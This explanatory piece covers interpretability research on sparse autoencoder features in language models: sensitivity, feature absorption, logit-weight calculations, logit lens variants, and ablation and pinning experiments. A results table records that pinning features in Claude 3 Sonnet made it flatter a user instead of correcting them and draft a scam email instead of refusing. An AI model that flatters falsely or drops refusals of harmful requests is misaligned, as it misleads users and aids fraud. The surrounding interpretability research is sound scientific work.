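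A low score in this kind of test might only mean that the feature's name is too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore tested features without using names. They collected 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, including its ten strongest examples, and asked a language model to write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

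When the method was applied to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, most of the features tested did well. But of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts written to match their examples. Of these 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or below.

The language model might have written poor imitations, so human judges rated its texts in a blind check. They saw 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of excerpts that did activate the feature.

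The 6% figure applies only to fairly common features that don't need much context. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing on shortened versions of their examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from this SAE. Their test also counts any activation above zero as a success.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs compared. SAEs with more features active per token had slightly higher sensitivity.

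Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK SAEs for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active. Among features that fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of features the SAE could keep active at once rose from 32 to 128. The total number of features made little difference. They call these features rare, but most features in Anthropic's dictionaries are far rarer, and their SAEs were much smaller than the ones Tian and colleagues studied. It is unclear which result applies more widely.

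Huang and colleagues found that in a TopK SAE, a feature just above the selection cutoff can drop out when a change of wording puts a competitor ahead of it. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A feature's strongest examples are usually well above the cutoff, so someone who tests only paraphrases of those will overestimate the feature's reliability. An extra training objective that keeps active features ranked above their competitors raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points.

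### Feature absorption

The penalty that SAEs use to keep activations sparse directly causes some gaps in sensitivity. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell it. A second feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

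The "short" feature had taken over representing the first letter, which the researchers call feature absorption. Its direction includes a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth the size of the one in the main feature's direction, but on "short" it activates about five times as strongly. Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. After the researchers removed that component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

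Training favours combining "starts with S" and "short" in one feature because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Let s be a unit vector for "starts with S", and t a perpendicular unit vector for whatever is particular to "short". Suppose the word "short" produces the activation vector s + t, and other S words produce s. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1 to rebuild s + t, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of activation. A single feature with direction (s + t)/√2 can rebuild it with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

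For this to work, the main S feature has to stay off when the word is "short". An encoder row of s − t achieves that:

on "short": (s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

on other S words: (s − t) · s = 1

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the penalty is lower with the exception, so the SAE learns a feature that has one. The main feature's direction is still exactly s, and the exception is visible only in its encoder row.

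Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An SAE recovered four properties perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one property could occur only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger or sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, several features often take the main feature's place together.

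The exceptions are hard to predict. *SAEBench* gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Its top examples would all begin with S, and a reader couldn't tell from them which tokens the feature misses. Finding those requires checking each token in a list of tokens that begin with S.

Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern that they call sharding, in which no feature covers the general case. Instead, several features share nearly the same direction, and each fires in its own set of contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, they found one feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The two have similar directions, but they rarely fire together. In a sample of text, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. Adding either direction to the model's activations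 raised the logit of the test token "aim" by a similar amount.

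## How is a feature's direct effect on the output logits calculated?

In a one-layer model, only fixed matrices and a normalisation step lie between a feature's direction and the logits, so researchers can estimate the feature's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text. In deeper models, the same calculation omits any effect the feature has through later layers.

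### From a direction to logit weights

Bricken and colleagues calculate the logit weights of feature i as

v_i = d_i W_down π L W_unembed

| Factor | Size in the 2023 model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| d_i | 512 numbers | The feature's direction, with one entry per neuron |
| W_down | 512 × 128 | The MLP's second matrix, from neurons to the residual stream |
| π | 128 × 128 | Subtracts the vector's mean from each of its entries |
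| L | 128 × 128, diagonal | Approximates the rescaling in layer normalisation |
| W_unembed | 128 × vocabulary size | The unembedding, from the residual stream to the logits |

The formula follows from how the SAE decomposes the MLP's activations. Feature i contributes f_i d_i to them, and W_down maps this to f_i d_i W_down in the residual stream. If the unembedding came next, the feature's effect on every logit would be exactly proportional to f_i.

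Layer normalisation comes first, however. It takes the residual-stream vector h, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ(h), and multiplies each entry by a factor g learned in training:

LN(h) = g × (h − mean(h)) / σ(h) + constant

Subtracting the mean and multiplying by g are both linear operations, and π does the subtraction exactly. Dividing by σ(h) is not linear, because σ(h) depends on everything in the residual stream, including the feature itself. The formula treats σ(h) as fixed, and L combines it with g.

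This approximation can go wrong in two ways. If σ at some input token is twice its assumed value, all of the feature's effects there are half as large as calculated, though the ranking of output tokens stays the same. The feature can also change σ. If it raises σ from 10 to 11, everything else in the residual stream has about 9% less effect on the logits, which the formula omits.

The toy feature from earlier, with direction (0.6, 0.8), shows the calculation. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, and one unit of activation in each neuron changes their logits as follows:

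| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Toy feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 4 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Token 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

For token 1, the feature's logit weight is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. For token 2, it is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Each neuron has side effects on tokens 2 and 4, but these cancel when the neurons are combined in the proportions set by the feature's direction. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore have a cleaner effect on the output than any one of those neurons. At an activation of 1.5, this feature changes the logits by (3, 0, 0, 0, −1.5).

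### Reading the positive and negative lists

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a feature's logit weights have no natural zero. Weights of (5, 3, 3, 3, 2) have the same effect as (2, 0, 0, 0, −1). Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero, because a few strongly favoured tokens hardly move the median. A positive weight then means that the feature raises a token's logit relative to that of the median token.

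A feature page shows the highest and lowest weights. A reader can estimate the change in a logit at a particular token of text by multiplying that logit's weight by the feature's activation on the token.

A feature's effect on a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. Suppose all five tokens in the example start at 20%. At an activation of 1.5, token 1 rises to 86%, token 5 falls to 1%, and the other three fall to 4.3% each, even though their logit weights are zero. The ratio of token 1's probability to token 2's grows by a factor of exp(2f), which is about 4.5 at an activation of 0.75 and about 20 at 1.5. Doubling the activation squares this factor, so weak activations have much less influence along this path than strong ones.

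Even large logit weights may have little effect. Bricken and colleagues note that a feature might be active only where other features make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. If token 1's logit is 20 below a rival's, raising it by 3 still leaves it 17 below, which makes token 1 about 24 million times less likely than the rival. The feature's activations might also be too small for the weights to matter, or the approximation of layer normalisation might be poor. Bricken and colleagues doubt that these problems arise in practice, because ablating the Arabic-script feature had the effects that its logit weights predict.

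### Why most weights are small but not zero

A histogram of a feature's logit weights typically has a large mass around zero and a much smaller group of favoured tokens far to the right. Bricken and colleagues, who leave out tokens that are extremely rare or never used, attribute the large mass to interference. The model might perform best if all those weights were exactly zero, but that isn't possible while it represents so many features in so few dimensions.

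A feature affects the output only through the 128 numbers in the residual stream, which must determine a weight for every token in the vocabulary. A vector that raises one token's logit therefore also changes the logits of other tokens whose unembedding vectors are not at right angles to it. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, positive or negative. If all unembedding vectors had the same length and random directions, raising one token's logit by 1 would typically move each of the others by about 0.09.

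If the small weights come from how a model happens to pack its features together, they should differ in Anthropic's second transformer, B, while the tokens the feature promotes most should stay the same.

### The journal-citation feature

Feature A/1/3949 fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, in citations such as "@pone.0082392". It occasionally fires on "pgen" and "pcbi", abbreviations for two related journals. In each case it predicts the full stop that follows. Its counterpart in the second transformer is B/1/3321. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98 over a large sample of text, but their logit weights are negatively correlated.

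Taken at face value, the negative correlation would mean that two features with almost identical inputs have opposite effects. But only the full stop has a large weight in both models, and every other token is in the range that Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference. A correlation across the vocabulary counts each token equally, so the one that matters is swamped. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, suppose the full stop's weight is ten standard deviations above zero in both models and all the other weights are independent noise. The expected correlation is then

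10² / (50,000 + 10²) ≈ 0.002

and the sign depends on the other 49,999 tokens. Those tokens hardly affect the prediction, since other parts of the model may already make them implausible after "pone". Training then has little reason to correct the feature's weights for them.

Such disagreement was widespread. The activations of the Arabic-script feature and its counterpart correlated at 0.91, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23.

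### The attribution score

To compare what features do in practice, Bricken and colleagues could have ablated every feature on every token of a text sample, but this would have taken a lot of computation. They used an attribution score instead. If t_j is the token at position j, feature i's score there is

attribution = f_i(t_j) × v_i(t_{j+1})

where v_i(t_{j+1}) is the logit weight of the token that actually comes next. With the toy feature at an activation of 1.5, the score is 3 if token 1 comes next, 0 if token 3 does and −1.5 if token 5 does. For A/1/3949, the next token is nearly always a full stop, so the interference weights almost never enter the calculation.

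Bricken and colleagues calculated these scores at a random sample of positions and correlated them between the two models. Features with highly correlated activations also had highly correlated scores. They concluded that features that fire together across models are useful for predicting the same tokens. However, some of the correlation between scores is expected because each score is proportional to the feature's activation. Two features that are inactive at the same positions both score zero there, whatever their logit weights.

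The score also ignores the probability the model already gives to the next token. If that token is k, a small increase in the feature's activation changes the logarithm of its probability at the rate

v_k − Σ_j p_j v_j

where p_j is the current probability of token j. The attribution score keeps only v_k. When all five tokens of the toy vocabulary have a probability of 20%, the rate for token 1 is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If token 1 is already at 99% and the others share the rest equally, the rate is only about 0.02. The attribution score is the same in both cases.

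### The logit lens

Most SAEs for deeper models work on the residual stream, so the formula doesn't need W_down, and multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding is enough to get a list of tokens. This applies the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The original logit lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token predictions, as if no layers followed.

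But later layers can change which tokens a feature promotes. Suppose the toy feature is in an early layer and its direct effect on the logits is still (2, 0, 0, 0, −1) per unit of activation. A later MLP responds to the feature with an output that adds (−2, 3, 0, 0, 0) to the logits. The total effect is (0, 3, 0, 0, −1), so the feature promotes token 2, although the logit lens lists token 1.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write out what the logit lens omits. For small changes, each later attention block or MLP passes on the vector it receives and adds a response J to it, so its effect is I + J, where I is the identity matrix. For two later blocks, the combined effect is

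(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

Every term is a path from the feature to the output. The logit lens keeps only I, the path that bypasses every later block. After layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B, 44 blocks remain, so there are 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) paths. Most of them may contribute very little, but the logit lens cannot show whether they do.

A plausible list of tokens doesn't prove that a feature acts mainly through the direct path. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates transformers into readable programs, describes components that affect the output mainly through a later attention head. Interpreting one of these requires multiplying its output by that head's matrix before applying the unembedding. Without this step, the token list describes a "side-effect" and the interpretation can be an illusion. Other components mainly affect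 which earlier tokens an attention head attends to, not the logits.

The logit lens also depends on directions meaning the same thing in a middle layer as at the output. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, this often holds for the residual stream but less reliably for activations inside attention blocks and MLPs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, even on the residual stream, the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

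### A clear list and a scattered one

According to Neuronpedia, feature 1956 of a layer 9 SAE for Llama 3.1 8B most raises the logits of "sake" (with a logit weight of 0.40), "purposes" (0.33), "reasons" (0.20) and "-profit" (0.20). Nearly everything in the top ten can follow "for", including the word endings "bidden", "geries" and "ays", which complete "forbidden", "forgeries" and "forays". The feature's automatic label misses this pattern and mentions only phrases with the article "a".

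Feature 4120 of a layer 17 SAE has almost the same label, "instances of the article 'a'", but Neuronpedia lists "Katz", "amusing", "fool" and "rarely" among its top ten tokens, all with weights of 0.05 or 0.06. The ten most negative weights are between −0.06 and −0.08, so the top positive weights don't stand out in magnitude.

Any feature will have a top ten tokens, even if its weights are pure noise. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If their weights were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average and the tenth-largest about 3.8, so the top ten would differ little, as they do for the layer 17 feature. For the layer 9 feature, the most negative weights run from −0.13 to −0.16 and look like noise. If they are, the standard deviation they imply puts the weight of "sake" about 11 standard deviations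 above zero, far too high to be chance.

A scattered list can mean that a feature works through later layers or that the SAE has not learned anything useful. The layer 17 feature has a listed density of 0.000%, which means it fired on at most 15 tokens in a sample of 3.1 million.

### The shape of the whole distribution

Looking at only the top few tokens can also miss a broad effect. Bloom and Lin (2024) examined the full distribution of each feature's effects across all tokens, for features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*. They measured each distribution's standard deviation, skewness (whether one tail is longer) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Most features had a roughly bell-shaped distribution with some outliers, which were often related words, but others fell into more unusual groups.

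- Partition features raise the logits of roughly half the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. The dividing line is usually whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. The clearest cases have two peaks.
- Prediction features have a heavy right tail. They raise the logits of a whole class, such as numbers, words in capitals or verbs of a particular form.
- Suppression features have a longer left tail and lower the logits of a class of tokens. Bloom and Lin were unsure whether there is a clear boundary between these and partition features.
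- Local context features have very heavy tails and promote a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks.

For a partition feature, the ten tokens at each end of the distribution may not show a pattern. Feature 4467's page was unclear, but when Bloom and Lin coloured its histogram by whether each token starts with a space, tokens without a space clearly had higher weights. About two thirds of GPT-2's vocabulary (33,135 tokens) starts with a space, so the median weight falls among these tokens. If the median is set to zero, a feature that broadly lowers their logits could look like one that raises the logits of the remaining third.

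Bloom and Lin also tested features against prepared sets of tokens, and the results depended on the sets they used. One test suggested that feature 2896 promotes boys' names, but the tokens whose logits it raised most included titles such as "Mr", and those whose logits it lowered most were related to women. Bloom and Lin thought the feature often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his", based on the examples that activated it most and some test prompts.

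They did not count how many features belong to each group or study other layers in detail. They also warned that a feature's direct contribution to the logits is only part of its effect.

### How many features have a readable list?

In 2026, Liu and Deng calculated direct effects for features from SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They applied the model's final normalisation to each feature's direction on its own, then multiplied by the unembedding to get a score for each token. They call a feature semantic if it passes three tests: its top ten tokens are spelt alike, the model's embeddings of those tokens are similar, and the scores of its top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of them. The cutoff for each test is the median value at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

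Averaged over layers, 24% of features passed in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 26% in the 9-billion-parameter one and 21% in Llama. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. For the larger Gemma model, the share was 51% with the loosest cutoffs tried and 10% with the strictest. The pattern across layers changed much less with the cutoffs. In Llama, almost no features passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last. In Gemma, the share was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end.

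The two families differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to calculate logits, while Llama has a separate matrix for each. In early layers, many features respond to the current token, so their directions are probably close to that token's embedding. Gemma's unembedding would then give that token a high score, and a clear list may partly describe the input token. For Llama, this shows up only if the encoder rows are compared with the input embeddings. Many features passed the three tests on that comparison in early layers, but very few did after the first third of the model.

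Liu and Deng also checked the lists with ablation. Setting a semantic feature to zero changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features with directions of similar length. They recorded only the size of each change, so the result doesn't show whether the features raised those logits, as the lists imply. They also tested each feature on its strongest example, where its effect should be unusually large.

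The tests would miss some features with a clear role. The layer 9 feature would probably fail because the tokens "sake", "purposes" and "bidden" are not spelt alike. The journal-citation feature would probably fail too, because nine of its top ten tokens are likely to be interference.

Other features affect attention. Liu and Deng multiplied feature directions by the matrices that determine which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. In a simulation where each feature could attend to every feature in the SAE, they counted the features that placed more than 95% of their attention on ten others in at least one head. About 54% of features in the larger Gemma model and about 10% in Llama met this threshold. In at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested, removing one of these features changed the relevant head's attention pattern far more than removing a comparison feature did. Such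 a feature can be important in the model even if its list of output tokens is meaningless.

### Adding the later layers back

Lee and colleagues' method, Query Lens, includes the responses of later blocks. It calculates these responses by running the model on a reference text. It then multiplies the feature's direction by the full product of I + J terms and applies the unembedding.

Lee and colleagues tested the resulting lists by holding features at several activation levels while the model read 100 neutral phrases, such as "Findings show that". They counted how many of the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking were also in each method's top 25. In four small models, the logit lens list included between 6% and 13% of these tokens, or about two or three of the 25, and the Query Lens list included between 9% and 15%. Query Lens had a larger advantage in earlier layers, where more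 blocks follow the feature. In two of the four models, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped.

These scores are low partly because of how the test ranks tokens. A token already near the top can't rise much, even if the feature greatly increases its logit. The test therefore favours tokens that start low, so a method could score badly even if it correctly identifies the largest logit changes.

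A response calculated on one text may also be different on another. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, averages over many texts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give the matrix for layer ℓ as

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

Each derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at position t changes the last layer's output at t′, where t′ is t or a later position. Multiplying a feature's direction by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding would give average logit weights that include the effects of later layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

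The average combines effects on the next token with effects on much later tokens, so the list may include words that the feature doesn't promote immediately. It also replaces a nonlinear calculation with a single matrix. Yan and colleagues measured the resulting error in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that it was largest in early layers, where the logit lens is also least reliable.

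## What happens to the next-token prediction when a feature's value is changed?

Researchers can measure a feature's effect by experiment instead of estimating it from logit weights. They run the model on some text, change the feature's activation partway through, run the remaining layers, and compare the new predictions with the old ones. They can set the activation to zero (ablation), hold it at a chosen value (pinning), or add the same amount to it at every token.

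### The three interventions

Let x be the model's activation vector at one token, f_i the activation of feature i there, and d_i the feature's direction. Each intervention replaces x with a new vector:

| Intervention | New vector | Change where the feature was inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − f_i d_i | None |
| Pinning at c | x + (c − f_i) d_i | Adds c d_i |
| Adding a | x + a d_i | Adds a d_i |

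The toy feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 1.5 on the input (0.9, 1.2). Ablation turns this input into (0, 0). Pinning at 3 and adding 1.5 both turn it into (1.8, 2.4), but at a token where the feature was inactive, pinning raises the activation to 3 and adding raises it to 1.5. Pinning therefore keeps the activation constant throughout a text, while adding preserves how it varies between tokens.

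Bricken and colleagues ablate a feature at every token of the context, which changes its value only at the tokens where it was active. Templeton and colleagues pin (or "clamp") a feature at every token the model processes. When they ablate a feature, they set it to zero at only one token, to isolate the effect of that activation.

In a one-layer model, the prediction at a given token is the same whether a feature is ablated only at that token or throughout the passage. No attention block follows the MLP, so changing a feature at one token cannot affect the predictions at others. In a deeper model, later attention blocks can carry the change to later tokens, so ablating a feature throughout a passage combines the effects of all its activations.

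### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE reconstructs x only approximately. If researchers replaced x with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, the model would lose both the feature and the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct (the reconstruction error), and they couldn't tell which of the two changed the prediction.

The SAE's reconstruction error can easily have a larger effect than the change to the feature. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their SAE's reconstruction, without removing any particular feature, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by 0.47 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

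On the input (1.2, 0), the toy feature's activation is 0.72 and its contribution is (0.432, 0.576). Each unit of the first neuron raises token 1's logit by 2, so the input raises that logit by 2.4. If this is the SAE's only feature, replacing the input with the reconstruction minus the feature leaves (0, 0), and the logit falls by the full 2.4. The feature accounts for only 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 of that drop, since each unit of its activation raises the logit by 2.

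One remedy is to add the error back. With x̂ for the reconstruction,

(x̂ − f_i d_i) + (x − x̂) = x − f_i d_i

which is why the formulas in the table start from x. Bricken, Cunningham, Templeton and their colleagues all edit activations this way. The alternative is to use the reconstruction in both runs, comparing x̂ with x̂ − f_i d_i. Both methods give 1.44 in the toy example, but they can disagree in a deeper model, where the effect of removing a feature depends on the rest of the vector.

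Adding the error back also restores any part of the feature that the SAE missed. The sparsity penalty pushes activations too low, so if the SAE assigns the toy feature 1.4 instead of 1.5, the missing 0.1 stays in the error and ablation doesn't remove it.

Ablation can also subtract a contribution that the feature never made. The input (1.2, 0) could come entirely from another feature with direction (1, 0), in which case the toy feature fires only through interference. Subtracting the toy feature gives (0.768, −0.576). Token 1's logit falls by 1.44, all of which came from the other feature, and the second neuron gets a negative value, which a ReLU neuron cannot have.

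### The toy feature's probabilities

Suppose the rest of the model gives the five tokens logits of (0, 2, 1, 0, 1). At an activation of 1.5, the toy feature adds (3, 0, 0, 0, −1.5). Ignoring layer normalisation, the results are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, feature ablated | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 6.7% | 49.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 18.3% |
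| Logits, feature at 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Probability | 63% | 23% | 8.5% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Logits, feature pinned at 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Probability | 97% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. If that is token 1, ablation raises the loss by 2.24 nats, from 0.46 to 2.70. The attribution score for the same case is 3.

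If token 2 comes next, ablation lowers the loss by 0.76 nats. The feature has no effect on token 2's logit, but ablating it lowers token 1's probability, and part of the lost probability goes to token 2.

Equal changes in activation don't have equal effects on the loss. Raising the activation from 0 to 1.5 lowers the loss on token 1 by 2.24 nats, but raising it from 1.5 to 3 lowers the loss by only another 0.43 nats, because the token is already likely.

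### Reading the coloured underlines

The underlines on Anthropic's feature pages show the results of ablation. Bricken and colleagues ran the model on each context with and without the feature and recorded how the log-likelihood of every token changed. A blue underline means that ablation made the token less likely, so the feature had helped to predict it. A red underline means that ablation made the token more likely, so the feature had hurt the prediction. (In describing one figure, they call the colours purple and orange.)

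The underline appears one token after the activation that caused it, because at each token the model predicts the next one. Suppose a feature fires on token B and helps to predict the next token, C. The page shows an orange background on B and a blue underline on C. For the journal-citation feature, the background is on "pone" and the underline should be on the full stop after it. When a feature fires on several tokens in a row, most of them have both markings, and each underline reflects the activation on the previous token.

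A token can have a red underline even if the feature doesn't lower its logit. In the toy example, token 2 gets a red underline if it comes next, even though the feature's logit weight for it is zero. The underlines also cover only tokens that appear in the text, so a feature that makes one wrong continuation more likely and another less likely may not show up in them.

### Testing logit weights with ablation

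Logit weights can overstate a feature's effect on the next-token prediction when the feature activates weakly, when rival tokens have much higher logits, or when layer normalisation is poorly approximated. Ablating the feature on real text tests for all three problems, because it uses the activations, rival tokens and normalisation that actually occur.

The toy feature's weight for token 1 is 2 no matter how weakly it fires, but at an activation of 0.01, ablating it raises the loss by only about 0.02 nats when token 1 comes next. If another feature raises token 2's logit to 23, token 2 is almost certain, and ablating the toy feature changes the loss on token 2 by about two billionths of a nat.

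In the case where token 2's logit is 23, ablating the feature would increase the loss by 3 nats on the rare occasions when token 1 came next. Someone who picked out one of those occasions would think the feature was important, so the test needs a representative sample of text.

Cunningham and colleagues ablated features in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. One feature fires mostly on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowers the logit of "s", the token that follows in possessives and in contractions such as "let's". The ablation lowered about 12,000 logits in total, but the researchers plotted only changes above 0.1 to keep the chart readable. Two other apostrophe features cover different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

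They also measured how ablating one feature affects others. One feature in the last layer fires inside brackets, and multiplying its direction by the unembedding gives a list of closing brackets. To find which features contribute to its activation, they took 20 contexts in which it was at least half its maximum, ablated features in the previous layer one at a time, and recorded how far the bracket feature's activation fell. Repeating this for earlier layers gives a tree of contributing features.

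### Ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used ablation to study how Claude 3 Sonnet completes a sentence that takes several steps to answer, about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct answer is Sacramento, and the wrong answer with the highest probability was Albany. For every active feature, they measured how much ablating it changed the difference between the Sacramento and Albany logits.

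The five features with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These match the steps a person might take to reach the answer. Most of them were not among the most active features. For example, the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

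Each ablation needs its own run of the model, so Templeton and colleagues often used an estimate first:

attribution = f_i × (g · d_i)

Here g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream, and g · d_i replaces the fixed logit weight in the one-layer model. This product accounts for the response of later layers only to a linear approximation. For the Kobe Bryant prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured ablation effects, compared with only 0.12 for activation.

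Templeton and colleagues describe the Kobe Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mainly reflected the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases most of the relevant computation happens before or after the middle layer, where they trained their SAEs.

### Pinning in Claude 3 Sonnet

When Bricken and colleagues pinned features in the one-layer model, the generated text matched the features' interpretations. Templeton and colleagues ran similar experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, usually pinning a feature to between −10 and 10 times its maximum activation. An SAE's feature activations are never negative, but pinning can set one to a negative value, which adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

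Anthropic's announcement of the research quotes some of the resulting text. The transit example appears in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a critical replication by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026).

| Feature | Value | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times maximum | "what is your physical form?" | "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", instead of an answer that it is an AI with no physical form |
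| Transit infrastructure | 5 times maximum | A request for the best way to a nearby grocery store | "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk" |
| Code error | Large positive | Correct code | A false error message |
| Code error | Large negative | Code with a bug | The output the code would have given without the bug |
| Sycophantic praise | High | A user's claim to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" | Flattery instead of a correction |
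| Scam emails | High | A request to write a scam email | A draft instead of a refusal |

Templeton and colleagues also added ">>>", which marks the start of a new line of Python, to the end of the prompt. When they then pinned the code-error feature at a large negative value, the model rewrote the code without the bug. They warn that this result depends on details of the prompt.

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. It would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10, and it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day when a user asked for a love story.

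These results test the interpretations because the researchers had worked out what each feature meant from the text that activates it, then fixed the feature's value on prompts where it was inactive. If an interpretation had been wrong, the resulting text could easily have been unrelated to it. But the published examples are selected successes. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 and found it sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

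Templeton and colleagues also compared pinning with a simpler method. It subtracts the average activations on a few texts without a concept from the average on a few texts with it, then adds a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations. They tried this on seven concepts for which pinning had already worked, so the comparison favours SAE features. The simpler method was about as effective as pinning for two of the concepts and gave no useful results for the other five. They note that with more examples it might do as well as pinning or better.

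### What ablation and pinning can establish

Ablating a feature shows whether it contributed to a particular prediction at its actual strength. Pinning tests whether pushing the activations along the feature's direction is enough to cause a behaviour, but not whether the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

Anthropic argues that the pinning results show features "causally shape the model's behavior" and are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The results show that the bridge direction can cause the model to write about the bridge. But ablation is needed to test whether the model relies on the feature when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

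Ronge and colleagues adopt the philosopher Timo Freiesleben's definition of representation, which requires more than pinning can show. Under this definition, a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben's example is a part that is active whenever the network adds numbers and that, when removed, leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

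Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature close to this example. It fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to be active on code with no addition, the model responded as if the code did add. They also report that the feature had one of the ten strongest attributions when the model had to run code that used an addition function. Attributions are evidence that the feature matters in ordinary use, but they only estimate the effect of ablating it and don't show that the model can't add without it.

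Ablating features one at a time can make each look unimportant when several do the same job. Suppose a second feature has the same logit weights as the toy feature and is also at 1.5. Together they give token 1 a probability of 97%. When token 1 comes next, ablating either feature alone raises the loss by 0.43 nats, while ablating both raises it by 2.67.

### Values outside the normal range

Templeton and colleagues usually had to pin features to values outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside related features, while pinning changes only one. If so, a single feature at its usual strength contributes only part of what produces a behaviour, and pinning it at ten times its maximum makes up for the related features that were left unchanged.

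Extreme values also put the model in states it never reaches on real text, and later layers may respond in ways that have little to do with the feature's normal role. Layer normalisation is one reason. If a pinned feature's contribution is perpendicular to the rest of the vector and ten times as long, normalisation shrinks the rest to about a tenth of its usual size, so the prompt has much less influence on the output.
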